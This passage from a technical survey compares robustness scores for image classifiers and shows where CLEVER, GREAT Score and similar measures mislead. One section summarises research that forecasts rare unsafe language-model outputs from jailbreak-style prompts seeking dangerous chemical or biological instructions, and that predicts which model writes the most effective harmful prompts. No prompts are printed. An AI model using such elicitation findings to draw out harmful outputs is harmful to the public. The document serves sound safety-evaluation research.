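CLEVER fails most clearly on networks defended with bounded ReLUs. On CIFAR, both the score and the attack's distance fell, and Weng and colleagues concluded that the defence was ineffective there. On MNIST, the score rose and they counted this as a success, but their own attacks fooled the defended network with smaller changes for all three rival classes, using CW in the l2 norm and I-FGSM in the l-infinity norm. For the least probable class, the average l2 score more than doubled, from 1.257 to 3.312, while the CW distance fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349.

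The network's rejected fits and unstable score were warning signs. The title of a second 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner lists the work that proposed this defence among those "not robust to adversarial examples".

### Eighteen ImageNet models

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made the broadest use of CLEVER as a measure of robustness in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, which compared 18 ImageNet models, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017). Several of the researchers had also worked on CLEVER, so this was not an independent test. They ran attacks on 1,000 images but computed l2 CLEVER scores for only 100 of them, because CLEVER is slower.

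Their main finding is that more accurate models tend to be less robust. They fitted lines through six models that offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, with these results:

CW distance = (11 · ln(error) + 21) × 10⁻⁶

CLEVER score = (4.6 · ln(error) + 12.5) × 10⁻⁶

Here "error" is the share of images that the model misclassifies. Both lines fall as models become more accurate, but the attack distance falls proportionally more. From AlexNet, which misclassifies 43.1 per cent of images, to NASNet, which misclassifies 17.3 per cent, the fitted CLEVER score falls by about half and the fitted attack distance by roughly 85 per cent.

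The two fitted lines cross at an accuracy of about 73 per cent. Above that, the fitted score is larger than the fitted distance, and at NASNet's accuracy it is about 2.6 times as large. This factor is rough because the published coefficients are rounded and the lines need not pass through any particular model, but rounding alone could not make the fitted score smaller than the fitted distance there. If both lines use the same scale, as their magnitudes suggest, CLEVER overestimated the robustness of the most accurate models on average.

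The scaling of l2 distances affects how the models rank. Su and colleagues divided each distance by the number of pixels to compare models that take images of different sizes. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, the l2 norm grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. Suppose two models tolerate the same change per pixel, and the first takes images with four times as many pixels as the second. The first model's l2 distance is twice as large, but after the division it is half as large, so it looks less robust. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels would treat the two equally.

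Each model's average also covered a slightly different set of images, because Su and colleagues left out the ones that model misclassified. They repeated the attack comparison on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly and found the same trend, but they did not report CLEVER scores for that set.

The study also shows that an attack's success rate can be a misleading measure of robustness. The CW attack has a confidence setting that requires the rival class's raw score to lead by a given amount. The sizes of the successful changes at lower settings showed that one of the small MobileNets was among the most vulnerable models. At a setting of 40, however, the attack almost never succeeded on it, because its raw scores covered a narrower range and a lead of 40 was harder to reach. CLEVER avoids this problem because it does not depend on the scale of the raw scores.

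Recent papers still cite CLEVER but don't always describe it correctly. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists it, correctly, as an estimate of a lower bound. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a newer score, wrongly places it among certified methods that provide provable lower bounds. The experiments in *RDI* use attack success rates as the gold standard and compare the new score with ROBY, another recent score.

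## Other scores that compare models without a guarantee

For each image, CLEVER estimates the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Other scores measure different quantities, such as the share of images on which a fixed set of attacks fails, or the probability that a random change alters the answer. Because these quantities differ, two scores can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders even when both are accurate.

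### Accuracy under a standard set of attacks

A model's robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change of size up to ε. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, so researchers run attacks and measure the share of images on which all of them fail. A successful attack produces an adversarial example, but attacks can also miss adversarial examples that exist. The measured share is therefore never below the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it, but the size of the error is unknown.

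*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient and moves the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest point at which the answer changes. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and needs only the model's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. One or two of the attacks fail almost completely against some classifiers, but in the paper's tests at least one always worked well. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a developer cannot weaken it by choosing bad ones.

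The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. If someone finds a stronger attack on a model, the organisers want to show the lower accuracy. They argue that a standard set of attacks is usually accurate enough, provided they restrict which models may enter. For example, they exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero, since AutoAttack relies heavily on gradients.

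*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 models on the leaderboard in July 2026. The last two columns describe the most robust model in each track.

| Data and radius | Models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Its accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 44.8% | 75.1% |
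| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% |

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, leads all four tracks. The newest model on the leaderboard is also from 2024. The ranking leaves out the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness. On unchanged ImageNet photographs, the most robust model is 12.2 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel argues against merging accuracy on unchanged images and accuracy under attack into one number, because any single number would hide part of the trade-off.

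Each track uses a single radius, and the ranking can depend on which radius is chosen. Suppose model A has a minimum adversarial distortion of 1 on every image, while model B has 0.4 on half of the images and 3 on the other half. Between radius 0.5 and radius 2, A's robust accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero, while B's stays at 50 per cent. Plotting robust accuracy against the radius gives two curves that cross. The area under each curve equals the model's average minimum distortion, which is 1 for A and 1.7 for B.

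Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that such crossings are common on the leaderboard. When they varied the radius, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the l2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models they ranked moved at least two places in the l-infinity norm. They propose ranking models by the gap between each model's curve and the best robust accuracy any model in the pool reaches at each radius. This avoids choosing a single radius, but adding a model to the pool can change the results of the others.

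They also built their own sets of attacks, which look for the smallest successful change instead of testing one radius. In the l2 norm, their set matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In the l-infinity norm, it did so on up to 10 of the 13. These results only compare attacks with one another, so if every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial examples, the best of them will still look optimal.

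### The probability that a random change alters the answer

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate how common inputs that change a network's answer are, rather than how close the nearest one is. They choose a distribution of inputs, such as the uniform distribution over a ball around an image, and estimate the probability that a random input from it changes the answer. This probability is zero for a robust network and otherwise gives a degree of robustness, where a verifier would only return "not robust".

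Plain sampling works when failures are common. If one input in a billion fails, however, it takes about a billion runs of the network to see a single failure. Webb and colleagues therefore use adaptive multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones:

1. Draw N random inputs from the ball and compute the margin at each.
2. Set a threshold so that a tenth of the inputs have margins at or below it. If the threshold would be negative, use zero.
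3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of inputs at or below the threshold.
4. Stop if the threshold is zero. Otherwise discard the inputs above it and copy the remaining ones at random until there are N again.
5. Move each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above the threshold. Then return to step 2.

In the three-neuron network, for example, the answer changes at 1.25, so in a ball of radius 1.2501 only the inputs from 1.25 to 1.2501 fail. They make up 0.0001/2.5002 of the ball, or about 0.00004. With perfect sampling, the thresholds would be as follows.

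| Round | Threshold for the margin | Share at or below it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0 | 40% | 0.00004 |

Each round estimates a share of at least a tenth, which a moderate sample can measure well. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes only about nine rounds. If the network is robust, the threshold never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen limit and report a probability of zero. In one experiment the limit was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

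The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture and gradient masking does not affect it directly. A positive result comes with actual adversarial examples, which prove that the network is not robust. A result of zero proves nothing, and the true probability may even be well above the limit. For example, the three-neuron network is robust at radius 1.2. If we cut a dent into its margin at x = 0.61, as before but a billion times narrower, the failure probability becomes about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The initial sample will almost certainly miss the dent. After one round, all the surviving inputs lie above 1.03 or below −1.13, because the margin is lowest near the ends of the interval, and later rounds move them further from the dent. The method would therefore almost always report zero. It works well when the margin falls gradually toward a failure.

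Webb and colleagues tested their method on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network with six inputs, all of which formal verification had already settled. The method found a counterexample for each of the 172 properties that had one and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed 8 of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, while their method took three seconds. On image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work, but it could not check the smallest estimates.

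The result also depends on the radius. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network as it was trained to be robust within an l-infinity radius of 0.1. Its failure probability at radius 0.2 fell during training, but at radius 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the data.

### Distance and probability can disagree

A model can have very few adversarial examples, all of them close, or a great many, all of them far away. Take two networks with one input and the starting point x = 0:

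g_A(x) = 1 − 200 · [ReLU(x − 0.30) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.31) + ReLU(x − 0.32)]
g_B(x) = 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Network A has a margin of 1 everywhere except in a narrow dip. Network B's margin falls steadily on both sides. The random inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that change the answer | 0.305 to 0.315 | 0.8 or more from the start |
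| Minimum adversarial distortion | 0.305 | 0.8 |
| Failure probability | 0.5% | 20% |

B is more than twice as robust as A by distance, but A is 40 times as robust as B by failure probability. Both rows are exact, so better estimates would not remove the disagreement. B is the better choice against an attacker who can choose any change of up to 0.5, because the attacker will find the inputs where A fails. A is better if the changes come from sensor noise spread over the whole interval. Webb and colleagues make the same distinction, and accept that the closest counterexample may matter more when there is an effective adversary.

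When a network has many inputs, the failure probability can be small even if a flat decision boundary passes close to the image. In the l2 ball around a CIFAR image, as calculated earlier, a flat boundary at a tenth of the radius from the center leaves only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ of the volume beyond it. Random changes almost never cross that boundary, but an attack that follows the gradient reaches it immediately. A low failure probability is therefore weak evidence of robustness against attackers.

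### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, propose a score that needs no attacks, no gradients and no real test images. A generative model, which turns random numbers into synthetic images, produces images of a requested class. The classifier must return a value between 0 and 1 for each class, such as a softmax probability. The score for one image is

√(π/2) · max(f_c − highest other f_j, 0),

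where c is the requested class and √(π/2) is about 1.25. Misclassified images score zero. GREAT Score is the average over all images, and Li and colleagues present it as a certified lower bound on the average l2 distance to a change of answer.

A simple example contradicts this. Take a two-class classifier with margin 100 − 1000x and a generator whose images all have x = 0. The classifier's answer changes at a distance of 0.1. Softmax turns a margin of 100 into probabilities of almost 1 and 0, so the score is 1.25, more than 12 times the true distance. The proof relies on a theorem, also used in randomised smoothing, that the average of a bounded function over Gaussian noise changes slowly when the centre of the noise moves. But GREAT Score uses the Gaussian numbers as the generator's inputs and adds no noise to the image that the classifier receives. The proof also applies the same shift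 to every image and bounds the average margin, while an attacker can choose a different change for each image. GREAT Score is therefore an estimate, which can be too high or too low.

It is very fast because it runs the classifier once per image. On 17 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, it took 0.007 to 0.038 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 to 61 seconds for AutoAttack. Li and colleagues used 500 synthetic images per model. All 17 average scores were below the average distances that the CW attack found.

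To test the ranking, they computed its rank correlation with the leaderboard. This correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The result depended heavily on the function that converts the raw class scores into values between 0 and 1.

| Output function | Rank correlation with the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Softmax | −0.50 |
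| Sigmoid after softmax | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.71 |
| Softmax after sigmoid | 0.90 |

Each function also has a temperature, a constant that controls how extreme the outputs are. Li and colleagues chose it by running the CW attack on the same images and picking the temperature whose scores best matched the attack's ranking of the models. They call the result the calibrated score and use softmax after sigmoid, which performed best in this comparison. The score that reached a correlation of 0.90 was therefore tuned with an attack, on the same 17 models used to test it. With a plain sigmoid and no tuning, the correlation was 0.66. A stronger test would choose the function and temperature using some models and then rank others.

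Calibration also pushes the scores towards their maximum of 1.25. Nine of the 17 calibrated scores lie between 1.199 and 1.216, while the attack distances for those nine models range from 1.29 to 1.94. Without calibration, two models with nearly equal attack distances, 1.253 and 1.285, scored 0.124 and 0.569.

On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.8, but the test had only five models, and 8 of their 120 possible orderings would correlate at least that well. The leaderboard also has no l2 track for ImageNet, so Li and colleagues compared their l2 score with accuracy under l-infinity attacks.

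The score is more convincing when it compares groups of images within one model, because the output function stays the same. Li and colleagues sent synthetic faces to six online services that classify gender. All six scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. As a check, they ran Square Attack on one service, DeepFace. DeepFace's accuracy under attack was 66 per cent on faces with glasses and 89 per cent on faces without.

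### Newer attack-agnostic scores

In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how quickly a model's class probabilities change as the input moves. They use the gradients of the log-probabilities to compute the Fisher information matrix. Its largest eigenvalue gives the rate of change in the most sensitive direction, and their robustness score is the average of 1 divided by this eigenvalue. The score has versions for users with full access to the model and for users who see only its outputs. It correlated with vulnerability to attacks on CIFAR, ImageNet and medical images.

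The score is not a distance, so it can't be compared directly with an attack's result on a single image. It also describes the model only at the original input, while CLEVER samples a ball around that input. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared l2 slope of the raw margin. As p approaches 1, p(1 − p) approaches zero and the score grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues regard this sensitivity to confidence as an advantage because they expect a confident model to be stable. But a model can be confident about one input and wrong about another very close to it.

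Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, measure how much the outputs of selected neurons change when the input changes, and count smaller changes as greater robustness. They tested the method on image and speaker recognition. It needs access to the network's internals. Because two architectures have no matching sets of neurons, a comparison between them depends on which neurons the tester selects.

Quad-CLEVER is a recent score based on CLEVER for attacks that make a person vanish from an image-recognition system's output. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) uses it to predict how much computation several attack algorithms will need in one case relative to others, and explicitly does not present it as a certified radius. Predicting relative computation is a more modest goal than estimating a distance, and one can test the predictions by running the attacks.

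### Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour

Extreme value theory is also used to test language models. A developer may try a thousand prompts before release, while users later send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n future prompts. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a random response to it shows some unwanted behaviour.

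For each prompt with elicitation probability p, they compute the score ψ = −log(−log p), which can be any real number. If the highest scores follow a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ is roughly a straight line in ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. The straight line implies the same factor for every further tenfold increase, so the exponent is 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is therefore an elicitation probability of 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7 per cent, even though possibly no prompt in a test set of 1,000 came close to that.

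CLEVER estimates the upper end of a distribution, and a finite sample may not come close to that end. Jones and colleagues instead forecast the highest value among a stated number of draws, so they can check the forecast by making those draws. They did this for up to 90,000 prompts, using test sets of 100 to 1,000. Most of the prompts were attempts to get four Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances.

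The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 future ones, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

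Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to predict which of two models would write the most effective harmful prompt for a given computing budget. The forecasts were right in 63 per cent of 223 settings, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the more frequent winner. They were right 79 per cent of the time when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, so large differences were easier to detect than small ones, as with CLEVER.

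The method needs either the model's token probabilities or many responses to each prompt. Future prompts must also come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and an attacker who adapts to the model breaks this condition. Jones and colleagues did not test such attackers. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, which is far fewer than the billions a deployed model receives.

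*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) continues this work with a way to estimate each prompt's risk using less computation. The paper forecasts the probability that at least one of n independent prompts has a risk above a chosen level. If a share q of all prompts is above that level, the probability is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, this is 63 per cent.

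### Using the same settings for every model

Two models can receive different scores because the tester measured them differently, even when the scores have the same name. For example, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports an average distance under the name CLEVER and interprets it in terms of how tightly a class's samples cluster. Anyone comparing models therefore has to state how the score is computed.

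The norm and the scale of the inputs must match across models. An l-infinity change of 8/255 on pixels between 0 and 1 is a change of 8 on pixels between 0 and 255. If one model's preprocessing divides each pixel by 0.25, the same change becomes about 0.125 at the network's input. The tester should measure every change on the image before preprocessing, and must decide how to treat models that take images of different sizes.

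A fair comparison uses the same images for every model and the same rule for misclassified ones. Suppose a model classifies 60 per cent of images correctly, with a distance of 1 on each of those. Its average is 1 if the tester skips the errors, as Weng and colleagues do for CLEVER, and 0.6 if errors count as zero, as in GREAT Score. Either rule is defensible. If the tester skips errors, the fairest set contains only images that every model classifies correctly.

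The ranking of models also depends on how many images are tested. Li and colleagues ranked ImageNet models with AutoAttack on random subsets of 10,000 images, and these rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking on all 50,000. For a robust accuracy of 75 per cent, 10,000 images give a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. If the score is an average distance, the tester can compute the difference between two models on each image and report the uncertainty of the average difference.

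When CLEVER scores are compared, the sampling radius, number of batches and batch size must be the same for every model, and the same program should compute every score. Attacks also need equal computing budgets. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists unequal budgets among the reasons why published attack results are hard to compare, along with different choices of models and metrics, and faulty implementations of attacks in public libraries. A weaker implementation of an attack makes a model look more robust, so if a tester uses different libraries for two models, the ranking may reflect differences between the libraries.

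### Raw class scores instead of probabilities

Researchers call the raw class scores logits, and the raw margin is the difference between two of them. For example, two classifiers with one input x, two classes and the starting point x = 0 might have raw margins of 2 − x and 20 − 10x. Both margins are positive below x = 2, zero at it and negative above it. The classifiers therefore give the same answer to every input, so a measure of robustness should not distinguish them.

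Dividing the raw margin by its slope gives 2/1 = 2 for one and 20/10 = 2 for the other, which is the exact distance in both cases. With two classes, softmax turns a raw margin m into a difference of probabilities equal to tanh(m/2), whose slope is

½ · |slope of m| · (1 − tanh²(m/2)).

This slope is greatest at the boundary, where m is zero. If the ball reaches the boundary, the steepest slopes are 0.5 and 5. At x = 0 the differences in probability are 0.76 and almost exactly 1, so the bounds are 0.76/0.5 = 1.52 and 1/5 = 0.20. Both are valid lower bounds on the distance of 2, but they make one classifier look more than seven times as robust as the other.

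The order of the scores can reverse when the sampling radius changes. In a ball of radius 1, all the inputs are far enough from the boundary that the second classifier's probabilities are nearly constant, so its steepest slope is about 0.0009. Without the cap at R, which the original CLEVER script leaves out, the first classifier would score 1.9 and the second about 1,100.

GREAT Score and the Fisher information score use probabilities by design. The table shows all these measures for the two classifiers, with softmax as the output function for GREAT Score.

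| Measure | Margin 2 − x | Margin 20 − 10x |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distance | 2 | 2 |
| Margin divided by slope, raw scores | 2 | 2 |
| Margin divided by slope, probabilities, R = 2 | 1.52 | 0.20 |
| GREAT Score for this input | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Fisher information score | 9.5 | 4.9 million |

The measures based on probabilities rank different classifiers as more robust. This may partly explain why GREAT Score depends on the output function, since models trained in different ways can differ greatly in confidence.

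Raw scores solve the problem only when the margins differ by a constant factor. Cubing the margin 2 − x also leaves every answer unchanged, but it lowers the bound from 2 to 0.17, because the cubed margin is 8 at x = 0 and its steepest slope within distance 2 is 48, at x = −2. Two trained networks can differ in this way even if nobody transformed their outputs, so equal settings do not ensure that margin divided by slope is equally far below the true distance for both models.

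### Checking the scores against an attack

A score meant to estimate the minimum adversarial distortion, or a lower bound on it, should not exceed the size of any change known to alter the model's answer. To check this, the tester can run a strong attack on every scored image, using the same norm, rival class and budget for each model, and report how often the score exceeds the attack's distance, along with the average score and average distance.

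A score that passes this check may still be too high, and if the attack is weaker against one model than another, the check misses more overestimates for that model. Including an attack that does not use gradients helps in case one of the models has masked gradients.

Replacing each score that exceeds the attack's distance with that distance would remove the proven overestimates, but it would make the score depend on the attack and could hide a fault in the method. If many scores are proven too high for one model and few for another, the difference between their average scores is not evidence about which model is more robust.
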